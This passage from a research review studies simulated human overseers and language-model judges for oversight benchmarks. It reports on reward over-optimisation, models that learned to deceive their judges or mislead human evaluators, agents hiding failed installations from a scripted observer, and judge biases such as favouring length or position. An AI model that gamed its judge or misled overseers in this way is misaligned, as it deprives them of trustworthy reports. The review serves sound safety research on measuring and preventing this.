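The models did this well only because they knew each person's first rating. When they had to guess it from the person's demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six produced too few extreme first ratings, and the second ratings they based on those guesses differed significantly from people's. By contrast, removing the demographic and personality details had no consistent effect on the three models tested.

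Researchers can therefore get the most useful ingredient, people's starting beliefs, only by asking people. An overseer's starting beliefs include a policy prior, which the designers of a scripted observer have to write down. A language model told to play "a 45-year-old software engineer" will use a prior of its own, which researchers will not know unless they ask for it.

Pohl and colleagues also warn of what they call simulation drift. In a simulation with several rounds, each round after the first starts from a belief the model produced rather than one a person reported, so errors may compound. Their experiment had only one round, so it did not test for drift. Drift would matter most for a simulated overseer who reads a long series of progress reports from the same agent.

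The topics in this study were also matters of opinion. The comments were public, so the models may have seen them in training, along with other people's reactions, which would make the simulations look better than they are. Anyone repeating the test for an oversight benchmark should include a simple baseline that predicts nobody changes their mind. People kept their first rating so often that this baseline may be hard to beat.

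### When a correct average is not enough

Errors that cancel out in an average belief may still affect a belief score. Suppose two overseers read a misleading report and only one sees through it. The table compares their real beliefs with two possible simulations.

| | First overseer's belief in the truth | Second overseer's belief in the truth | Average belief | Average logarithmic loss (bits) |
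|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real overseers | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.74 |
| Simulation with both neutral | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Simulation with the two swapped | 10% | 90% | 50% | 1.74 |

The neutral simulation matches the average belief exactly but understates the loss by 0.74 bits, because it leaves out the overseer who was confidently wrong. A bias towards neutral answers can therefore make a misleading system look safer than it is.

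The simulation that swaps the two overseers is wrong about each of them by 80 percentage points but still produces the right average score. That error would be acceptable in a benchmark that reports only an average, but not in one meant to show which overseers are vulnerable. Designers therefore need to compare the full range of simulated beliefs with that of human beliefs. In the study by Pohl and colleagues, the spread of final ratings differed significantly from people's for every model, including those with no detectable average bias.

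### Reproducing experimental effects

A belief effect is a difference between two conditions, so simulated participants could get the absolute level of people's beliefs wrong and still be useful if they reproduced such differences. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. They rebuilt 12 published experiments so that language models could take part, named the collection HumanStudy-Bench, and scored 45 hypotheses that later human studies also supported. One hypothesis is that people prefer a sure option when a problem describes gains and a gamble when the same problem describes losses.

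Ten models took part under four designs, which ranged from no description of the participant to a full life story. For each hypothesis test, the researchers estimated the probability of a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect, from the human data and from the simulated data. The agreement score is the probability that the two match:

agreement = P(both positive) + P(both negative) + P(both no effect)

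Suppose the human data make a positive effect 95% likely and no effect 5% likely, while the simulated data put those probabilities at 10% and 90%. Agreement is then 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.14. The best combination of model and design had an average agreement of 0.59. On a separate score for the size of the effects, where 1 is an exact match and 0 is the expected score for unrelated numbers, no combination exceeded 0.29.

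When the human study found an effect, half of the simulated results showed either no effect or the opposite one. When the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size. In the problem about gains and losses, models often chose the sure option under both wordings. A scripted Bayesian observer would also ignore the change of wording, because it carries no information. Replacing the script with a language model therefore doesn't guarantee more human-like errors.

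Richer descriptions of the participant helped only a little. Telling the model to act as a human participant brought no overall improvement, and adding demographic details raised average agreement by 0.034. Life stories improved some effects and worsened others.

Most of these experiments are well known, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of them, and Pohl and colleagues cite evidence that models behave more like people in familiar games than in unfamiliar ones. Models could therefore imitate people less well on a new task, such as reading an agent's log. But noticing whether a log mentions an error may be easier to simulate than a subtle psychological bias. Pohl and colleagues also cite a large replication of psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced the main effects but exaggerated their size.

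### Simulated customers

Some observers have to interact with the system as well as read about it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests for an airline or a shop and a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models, using the same agent throughout. The people then rated the agent in a survey, and the researchers compared their ratings with language models' ratings.

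They summarised the comparison in a User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of these cover the customer's behaviour: communication style, how much information they give at once, how they deal with uncertainty, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each is an average over several measurements, scored as

score = 100 × 2 × (smaller of the two values) / (human value + model value)

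People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives GPT-4o a score of 48 on that measurement. The fifth score reflects whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulated customer as with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth reflects how closely the model's survey ratings match people's. The table shows five of the results. People score below 100 because the researchers compared separate groups of people, and the groups differed.

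| Customer | Style | Information | Uncertainty | Reaction | Agent's success | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 87.5 | 73.3 | 69.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22.1 | 55.7 | 72.1 | 56.9 | 85.7 | 78.3 | 61.8 |

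DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. Simulated customers were generally too polite and helpful. A real customer might start by asking for help with a return, while a simulated one gives a full name, email address, order number and date. When the agent made mistakes, simulated customers tended to suggest another approach instead of complaining. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. An oversight benchmark could have the same problem. A simulated overseer who volunteers every relevant detail and patiently asks the right follow-up question would make an agent look easier to supervise than it is.

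General capability did not reliably predict realism. More capable models tended to score higher within OpenAI's GPT series, but this did not hold reliably for other families. The small Qwen2.5-7B had a higher index than the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 66.0. The general-purpose models in the main comparison date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but these results give little reason to assume so. Prompting also had mixed results. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its index on a set of 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

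A benchmark's designers shouldn't choose an observer by its overall index. Four of the six scores concern how a customer talks, which is irrelevant to an observer who reads a log and reports a probability. Claude 3 Haiku's ratings were the closest to people's in the main comparison, even though its index was among the lowest.

The survey results also show a bias when a language model acts as the judge. When GPT-5.1 rated people's conversations with the agent, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than those people did, a gap of 55% of the scale. It also gave higher scores for whether a customer would use the agent again, but slightly lower scores for whether the agent had completed the task.

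People's judgements of success may be wrong. τ-bench automatically checks the final state of a database, and participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the cases that this check marked as failures. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the check, which marks valid alternative solutions and correct refusals as failures. But some participants may have wrongly believed that the agent had done what they asked. A belief benchmark has to separate these explanations because it is meant to detect false beliefs, such as a customer's belief that a failed refund went through.

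### Different simulators and different people

Replacing one simulated customer with another can also change an agent's score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a developer could report an improvement of about 9 points without changing the agent.

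The researchers then recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by the agent's success rate with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design. The average with US participants was close, at 45.2%, but the gap at each level averaged 15.1 points. The simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks (0% compared with 30.8% for people) and overestimated it on moderate ones (60% compared with 39.0%).

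Some of this pattern may be due to chance. The researchers estimated each task's difficulty from only five simulated runs, then used those same runs as the simulation's prediction. A task that the agent completes 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so the hardest group probably included some tasks that only seemed that hard by chance. A new set of simulated runs would give a fairer estimate of the gap.

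This problem affects comparisons between groups of people less, because every group is compared with the same simulated results. For US speakers of Standard American English, the average gap was 11.7 points and the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time. For speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), the gap was 20.3 points and the success rate 39.4%. The difference in success rate between the dialects was largest among people aged 55 and over, at about 19 points, but that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Differences in success rate between countries were not statistically significant.

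Neither study shows whether simulated customers would rank agents as people do. Seshadri and colleagues used only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated their analysis with another agent and found that their ranking of the simulated customers stayed largely the same, but that result doesn't compare the agents. They recommend testing agents broadly with simulated customers, then checking with people on a smaller set of tasks that the agents stay in the same order.

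### Can a model ignore what it knows?

A language model simulating an overseer may have to answer as if it had not read something a real overseer would never have seen, such as an error message. This happens when the benchmark's prompt contains the whole episode and a note listing the parts the overseer can't see.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested this ability with 480 short scenes. In one, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said, and the character replies that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse. Each scene has a twin that hides a different object in a different place, which makes it possible to correct for lucky guesses:

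net use = share of replies with the scene's own hidden fact − share with the twin's hidden fact

Across 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, net use was 67 percentage points for speech that the character couldn't understand and 72 for speech it couldn't hear. Most of these models answered correctly when Zhang asked them separately what the character could perceive. So a model can understand what an overseer can see and still not answer accordingly. The hidden facts also affected characters' choices between two places to search. Changing the hidden fact to one of the places made characters 49 to 63 percentage points more likely to choose that place.

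Current proprietary models did much better. Five of the six that Zhang tested rarely used the hidden facts, and GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reached 26 points in one condition but dropped to 3 with more reasoning. However, a model that did well in one format could do badly in another. Changing only the layout of the scene data raised the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points, and four format changes together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21.

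The reliable solution is to give the model only what the character can observe, which stopped the leak in Zhang's tests. Designers of an oversight benchmark can do the same, since they know what the overseer sees. They should give the simulated overseer only the log and keep the full record for the judge.

Filtering the prompt can't remove what a model learned in training. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the company Dalpha tested whether this knowledge affects answers in simulated consumer surveys. They paired obscure real items with invented ones with similar names, such as psyllium husk (a fibre supplement) and "Psyllyer humb". They told the simulated consumer that it had never heard of the item and asked it for a rating from 1 to 7.

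When asked directly, the simulated consumers never claimed to know a real item. But they rated real items with a favourable factual record 0.32 points higher than the invented versions, averaged over five models. For items with an unfavourable record, the average difference was only 0.08 points because opposite effects largely cancelled out. Real items were rated 0.36 points lower than the invented versions on questions about a documented hazard, and 0.44 points higher on questions about a company or organisation.

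Lee and colleagues had no human comparison group, so these differences don't prove that the simulations were unrealistic. A person who had never heard of psyllium husk might also trust it more than an invented product, just because the name sounds more plausible. The experiment shows that when a model says it doesn't know something, that knowledge may still affect its answers.

For an oversight benchmark, what a language model learned in training is mainly a problem when the simulated overseer is supposed to lack expertise. A model playing an office manager may recognise from an obscure warning that an installation has failed, which a real office manager would miss. But the model can't know from its training whether an agent hid an error in a particular run if the benchmark's designers generated the run after that training and varied the outcome. Where expertise matters, the designers could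 use invented software and error codes, as Lee and colleagues used invented products, although real overseers would then have to learn them too.

### Agreement between judges and people

A language-model judge needs to see the relevant facts and can be useless without them. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge misses an error when it sees only the answer, but flags it when it also sees the three passages the answer should rest on. The paper also reports that feedback from a judge without such source material can be worse than no feedback. A judge that reads only an agent's final report will have the same difficulty checking claims about files the agent never opened.

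A judge's agreement with people depends on what it is judging. Akbulut and colleagues' judge of manipulative cues did well on clear cases but often disagreed with human raters on harder ones. Agreement is also weak on emotional support. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.40 between its judge's ratings and people's, which falls to 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. The correlation between human raters on such questions is also only about 0.45.

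Part of the disagreement comes from known biases. Judges that compare two answers may favour one because of its position, usually the first. If a judge prefers the first of two equally good reports 60% of the time, an agent whose reports always come first will win 60% of such comparisons. Running every comparison in both orders brings this back to 50%.

Judges also tend to give higher scores to longer answers, so an agent could improve its score by padding its reports. Comparing a judge with human raters may not expose this bias, because people rating conversations also favour length and fluency, as Huang and colleagues point out. Some judges give higher scores to text they wrote themselves, which is a problem when a company uses its own model to judge its agents against a competitor's. Using judges from several developers reduces this problem but doesn't remove biases that the judges share.

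Running the same judge repeatedly can give a false sense of precision. Huang and colleagues found that differences between judges were about 15 times larger than differences between two runs of the same judge. When they rewrote the scoring guide so that judges counted specific things, disagreement between strong judges fell by 85%, though a weak judge hardly improved. For an oversight benchmark, this favours questions such as "does the report mention that some files remained unopened?" over "is the report honest?"

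Language-model judges are cheap enough that using several is practical. Huang and colleagues spent about $541 on roughly 17,800 judged conversations, or 3 cents each, far less than a human participant would cost.

### Are judges measuring the right thing?

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers adopted language-model judges before establishing what the judges measure. They apply the social-science concepts of reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it reflects what the researchers meant to measure. A judge that treats every omission in a report as honest would be perfectly reliable, but it would not be a valid measure of whether the report misleads readers.

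Researchers usually defend a judge's validity by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings may not be valid either. Studies of text quality often define their criteria vaguely or not at all, and use different instructions and scales. When human raters are very uncertain, the correlation between their ratings and a judge's scores can look artificially high.

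Chehbouni and colleagues' main example is SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings of news summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, using a definition that covered grammar and the quality of individual sentences. Later papers tested language-model judges against these ratings but changed the task. One used a scale from 1 to 3, another included a scale from 1 to 100, and one gave the judge no definition of fluency. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that judges depart from the prompt's definition of a criterion and mix up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance.

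This argument weakens the case for judges, but it also weakens some of the evidence against them, because a judge that disagrees with human ratings isn't necessarily wrong if those ratings are unreliable. Huang and colleagues propose validating judges without human ratings. They check whether judges from different developers agree, whether a result holds up with other judges, and whether the judges reproduce a known ranking of older and newer models.

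The weakness of this approach is that judges can agree by making the same mistake. Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, and they may all give an agent's confident summary more credit than a person would. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't replace a human study using the same scoring guide.

Answers on a belief benchmark are easier to check than ratings of emotional support. A judge with the full record can check whether an agent opened a file, while there may be no correct answer to how warm a reply is. What each overseer believes is also a fact, and researchers can ask them about it. Low agreement between overseers therefore shows how much their beliefs differ and is no reason to stop consulting them.

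### Benchmarks that score effects on users

Two recent benchmarks use language models as both simulated users and judges to study how AI affects people. One of them, *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), is designed to measure whether assistants support people's control over their own lives. It covers six behaviours, including correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. Language models wrote 3,000 messages from simulated users and checked the messages' quality. Each of 25 assistants replied once to each message, and a judge scored the reply.

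The judge deducts points from a starting score of 10. In one test, a student asks for guidance on a statistics problem but asks not to be told the answer. Claude 3 Haiku, an early Claude model, explained the answer directly. It lost 7 points for giving a complete solution, 5 for a method that required no thought from the student, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for offering no direction for further learning. These deductions total 18, so the score was 0.

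In the misinformation tests, the simulated user writes a paragraph containing one false claim, and the judge is told which claim is false before scoring the reply. This is a good use of a judge because it has a specific fact to look for. But the simulated user never reads the reply, so the tests can't measure whether a correction would have convinced anyone.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared four language-model judges and collected scores from 468 people for some of the replies. This comparison tests whether people and judges evaluate a reply alike, but it doesn't measure the reply's effect on its reader. The researchers discourage treating the result as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise.

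ImpactBench, from MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, uses whole conversations to test for 809 behaviours. Of these, 460 are desirable, such as recommending professional help, and 349 are harmful, such as making value judgements on the user's behalf. Each behaviour has six scenarios, half with a teenage user and half with an adult, which makes 48,540 conversations across ten models. A simulated user follows a persona and raises certain points at set moments, so that every model faces the same critical situations. A judge decides whether the behaviour occurred. The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided harmful ones in 53.1%.

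The scenarios deliberately put the models under pressure, so these percentages do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Each scenario gives the user a hidden adversarial goal and describes what would count as a failure. This suits a stress test, but it would be a poor starting point for measuring the user's beliefs, because hidden information can easily affect a character's answers.

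ImpactBench has had more human validation than most benchmarks of this kind. Its internal experts agreed with the judge's verdict in 80.5% of assessments and disagreed in 6.9%, but they were reviewing verdicts the judge had already given, which may have encouraged agreement. The judge reached the same verdict all three times in 82.5% of conversations. A panel of outside experts gave 297 ratings across 18 behaviours, and the majority view matched the judge in 83.3% of cases. On some behaviours, the experts agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

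The internal experts also considered 81.4% of the sampled conversations realistic, but a conversation can look realistic without being typical. Any one of the polite, well-organised customers in Zhou and colleagues' study could pass for a real person. The problem is that nearly all of them behave that way, which researchers can detect only by comparing many simulated conversations with many real ones.

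MIT Media Lab describes its measures as behavioural proxies and notes that a model can pass a test of supporting agency without making users more autonomous. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues doesn't consistently predict belief change, which is a reason to take that caveat seriously. OverclaimBench has the same limitation because it scores only the content of agents' reports.

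## What happens when an AI system is trained to satisfy its overseer?

Researchers usually check a simulated overseer on episodes that weren't chosen with it in mind. Training changes which episodes the overseer sees, because a system rewarded for satisfying it produces more of whatever it approves, including behavior it approves by mistake.

Suppose an agent faces review tasks that are mostly too hard for it. It writes a sound report 10% of the time, an obviously flawed one 88% of the time, and a flawed but convincing one 2% of the time. If a judge accepts the sound reports and the convincing ones and rejects the rest, its accuracy is 98%. But it accepts only 12% of the reports, so if the developers keep only those, the judge's error rate on the reports they keep is about 17%.

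Training goes further than filtering because it changes how often the agent writes each kind of report. If the agent can't yet do better reviews, writing more convincing reports may be the easier way to win approval. Suppose the convincing but flawed reports rise from 2% to 32% of the total, while the sound ones stay at 10%. Approval rises from 12% to 42%, but about three-quarters of the accepted reports are flawed and the agent's work is no better than before. This is over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking. When the overseer sees only part of an episode, it can take the form of the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe.

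### Two scores that come apart

Measuring over-optimisation requires a proxy score to train on and a true score to compare it with. Careful human judgements are too expensive to collect throughout training, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large model's scores as the true scores. They trained smaller models to imitate those scores, then optimised language models to score highly on the smaller models. The proxy score kept rising, but the true score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

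The simplest method they studied generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, they fitted the curve

gain in true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the system's answers from where they started, α is the benefit of the first small step, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors take over. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. A developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell which side of the peak the system is on.

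### Training against language-model judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same design with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, then trained language models against each small judge for up to 1,200 steps. Some small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement with the gold-standard judge on ordinary answers, and 0 means chance agreement.

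| Small judge | Agreement before the systems trained against it | Gold-standard score of those systems |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, immediate score | 87.8 | Peaked, then fell |
| The same, with a scoring guide for each request | 89.7 | Peaked, then fell |
| 4 billion parameters, reasons first | 85.1 | Peaked, then fell |
| The same, after also learning from the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

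The only judge that seemed to succeed had lower agreement than either of the larger judges, and the judge with the highest agreement in the table failed. Among judges that scored immediately, larger ones generally produced a higher peak and a later fall, but none prevented the fall.

The success in the bottom row was also misleading. When the researchers read more than 100 responses from one of these systems, they found that it had learned to deceive the gold-standard judge rather than help the user. Rewriting the judge's instructions to target the trick didn't stop the deception. The responses also deceived GPT-4.1, which judges a popular benchmark in a different format. On that benchmark, a system with only 8 billion parameters scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Checking a judge's verdicts with a second judge therefore offers limited protection, even when the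 second judge played no part in the training.

Over-optimisation is easier to see when answers are plainly right or wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as its judge. The judge's approval kept rising, but the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, even though the reward was the average of eight verdicts on each answer.

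Accuracy improved when the researchers added a critic. In this version, which they call debate, the same model also learned to argue that its own solutions were wrong, and the judge read both sides. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and was much more stable afterwards than without the critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. However, the critic also introduced a new source of error, because early versions wrote at such length that the judge sided with them on almost every problem. The method worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments.

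Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared judges of different strengths. Small language models learned to solve school maths problems, and the judges assessed each solution without seeing the correct answer. The table shows the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 200 problems it had not trained on.

| Judge's parameters | Answers the judge accepted, start and end | Answers that were correct, start and end |
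|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 78%, 99% | 61%, 43% |
| 3 billion | 69%, 90% | 61%, 59% |
| 7 billion | 66%, 78% | 61%, 61% |

Someone who relied on the largest judge would report a 12-point improvement where there was none. The share of the system's wrong training answers that this judge accepted rose from 22% to 54%. When Wang rewarded the same system for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so it was capable of improving.

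The two studies suggest different explanations for how quickly a judge fails. Kenton and colleagues describe the problem as worst when the judge is weaker than the system, a concern for people overseeing very capable AI. Wang found that the judge's own skill mattered more than this gap. Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones accepted fewer wrong answers after training (a correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). But 12 pairings are too few to rule out an effect of the gap, and only one judge was smaller than the system it judged. Under either explanation, a benchmark's designers should test a judge on outputs from the systems it will score, because its general reputation is a poor guide to how well it will judge them.

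Giving the judge the facts is sensible but not always enough. In an experiment from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge was given the correct answer. The scores it gave still rose sharply, while the system's accuracy on test problems peaked early. Penalizing the system for moving too far from its original version prevented the worst of this, but the same type of penalty failed in the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, so it isn't reliable.

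Over-optimisation can occur without retraining a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an AI system's instructions to improve a judge's score. The judge gave higher scores to answers containing certain terms, so the program had the system use them in every answer, which added nothing of substance. The developers had made a similar mistake with the judge, adjusting its prompt until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 directories of code. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them only 51.9% of the time.

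A judge's errors can also make a system too cautious. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges doubt a certain kind of correct answer, a model trained on their verdicts learns to withhold such answers, even though it has the knowledge to give them. Using a panel of judges doesn't help if they all share the doubt. In an oversight benchmark, judges that distrust every claim that a review was complete could teach agents to stop making such claims even when they are true.

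### Training that misleads people

Developers can reject a bad answer that satisfies a judge if a person would recognise it as bad. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people recognise such answers as bad. They trained language models on two tasks and had people evaluate answers from before and after training, without saying which were which.

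In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers knew the right answers in both tasks.

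The training reward was computed automatically, not given by the evaluators. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, which are programs that predict human approval. One was trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

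| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from evaluations of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, from general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column shows the false positive rate. Wen and colleagues' summary gives the increases as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong answers for both. Overall approval also rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points, depending on the reward, while correctness barely changed. In the top row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

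Less effort doesn't explain the result, because evaluators used the full three minutes for reading both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it. Errors in the answers had become harder to spot. Arguments for wrong choices were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. Faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote, although the training hadn't used the evaluators' tests.

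The programming reward also shows the danger of validating a stand-in only on ordinary episodes. On programs from before and after training, passing the two simple tests correlated at 0.59 with an evaluator's verdict, while two evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other. By that measure, the tests were nearly as good as a second evaluator, yet training against them produced programs that misled people.

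When the researchers instead rewarded the models for true correctness, the models became more accurate and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than training in general, caused most of the problem. The researchers also tested a detection method that could almost perfectly identify faulty code from a model deliberately trained to produce it. The method did little better than chance on the models trained with flawed rewards. A benchmark validated only on agents instructed to hide their failures could therefore miss agents that learned to mislead as a side effect of training.

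The evidence has limits. The false positive rates come from roughly 100 questions per task, so sampling error alone is about 13 percentage points either way on each increase, assuming the answers are independent. The programming result is less certain than the other because it depends on only 10 evaluators, although 9 of them did worse after the training. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old. The time limits were also severe. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people would take around 15 minutes to read, so these evaluators resemble a hurried overseer more than a careful one.

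In the 2026 experiments with language-model judges, approval and correctness also diverged in newer models. But these experiments had no human evaluators, so they don't show whether the effect Wen and colleagues found would be similar in size today.

### Training answers that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to use a model verifier to make answers easier for people to check. They used school maths problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. The prover was told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It was rewarded most for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when helpful, and with incorrect ones when sneaky.

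Each round of training had two stages:

1. A new verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. A new prover learned to convince that verifier in both of its roles.

Later verifiers had therefore been trained on the tricks that fooled earlier ones. They became harder to deceive, and the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution.

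The researchers aimed for two properties that a benchmark could also adopt. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could produce. High accuracy on ordinary solutions is evidence of completeness but not of soundness, because a sneaky prover searches for incorrect solutions that the verifier will accept. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could test soundness only against a limited set of attacks.

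To find out whether the benefit extended to people, they gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. They compared three kinds of prover:

- **The starting model** wrote solutions that people could check fairly reliably, but it was the least accurate at maths.
- **A prover trained only for correct answers** was the most accurate at maths, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unreadable. People judged them less accurately and more slowly.
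- **The helpful prover** became more accurate over successive rounds, and people judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly as well. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the starting model's.

Kirchner and colleagues graph the contractors' accuracy without stating percentages, so the direction of these changes is clearer than their size. The helpful prover remained less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a gap they call a legibility tax.

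The evidence that losses also carry over to people is weaker. In an earlier pilot, contractors became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on. But only 10 people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they might have become tired or bored. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a model rewarded only for correctness misled people much less than one rewarded for approval. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, rewarding only correctness made solutions hard to check. These results are compatible, because rewarding only the final answer removes the incentive to be clear as well as the incentive to persuade. An overseer who can't follow a solution is more likely to be left not knowing whether it is correct than to form a false belief about it.

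The most encouraging result for benchmark designers is that a verifier much weaker than a person helped train the prover to give answers that people could check. A simulated overseer may therefore not need to match human ability if it has been trained on misleading examples. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked well, but a much smaller one made training unstable. One as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

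The method also needs a supply of correct answers, and it was tested on only one fairly easy set of problems. A reader can check a solution to a school maths problem from the solution alone, but to check an agent's report, the verifier would also need a record of the agent's actions.

### Finding the weak points of each stand-in

Designers can calculate the weak points of a scripted Bayesian observer before training any agent. For example, the earlier observer assumes that an agent hides one failed installation in ten, so its confidence in success is 96% after a clean log and zero after an error. Installations succeed 70% of the time whether or not the agent hides failures, but the observer's average confidence is 67% if the agent shows every failure and 96% if it hides them all. Training an agent to maximise that confidence would therefore teach it to hide failures.

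They can also calculate the effect of a better reward. For example, rewarding the agent for the accuracy of the observer's beliefs would encourage it to show every failure. But this reward also has loopholes. The agent could avoid difficult installations and report that it attempted nothing, which would leave the observer in no doubt. It could also bury a failure deep in a long log. Calculations about the script can reveal the first loophole but not the second, because that one depends on how people read.

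Psychology gives designers a partial list of people's weak points, including confirmation bias and under-reaction to strong evidence. Wen and colleagues' experiment shows why the list will never be complete. Designers would have struggled to predict from studies of coloured chips that evaluators would trust a program more because its code was too tangled to read. People have the advantage of being able to learn. An overseer who discovers a hidden failure will probably trust the next clean log less, whereas the judges in most of these experiments stayed fixed throughout training.

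Designers who use a language-model judge have no formula to analyse and no decades of psychological research to consult, so they have to find its weak points by experiment. The results from Liu, Yu and colleagues show that agreement on ordinary answers is a poor guide to those weak points. A better test is to train a system against the judge and have people inspect the system's output. People can also attack judges deliberately, so designers of a benchmark that ranks competing companies should expect some entrants to try.

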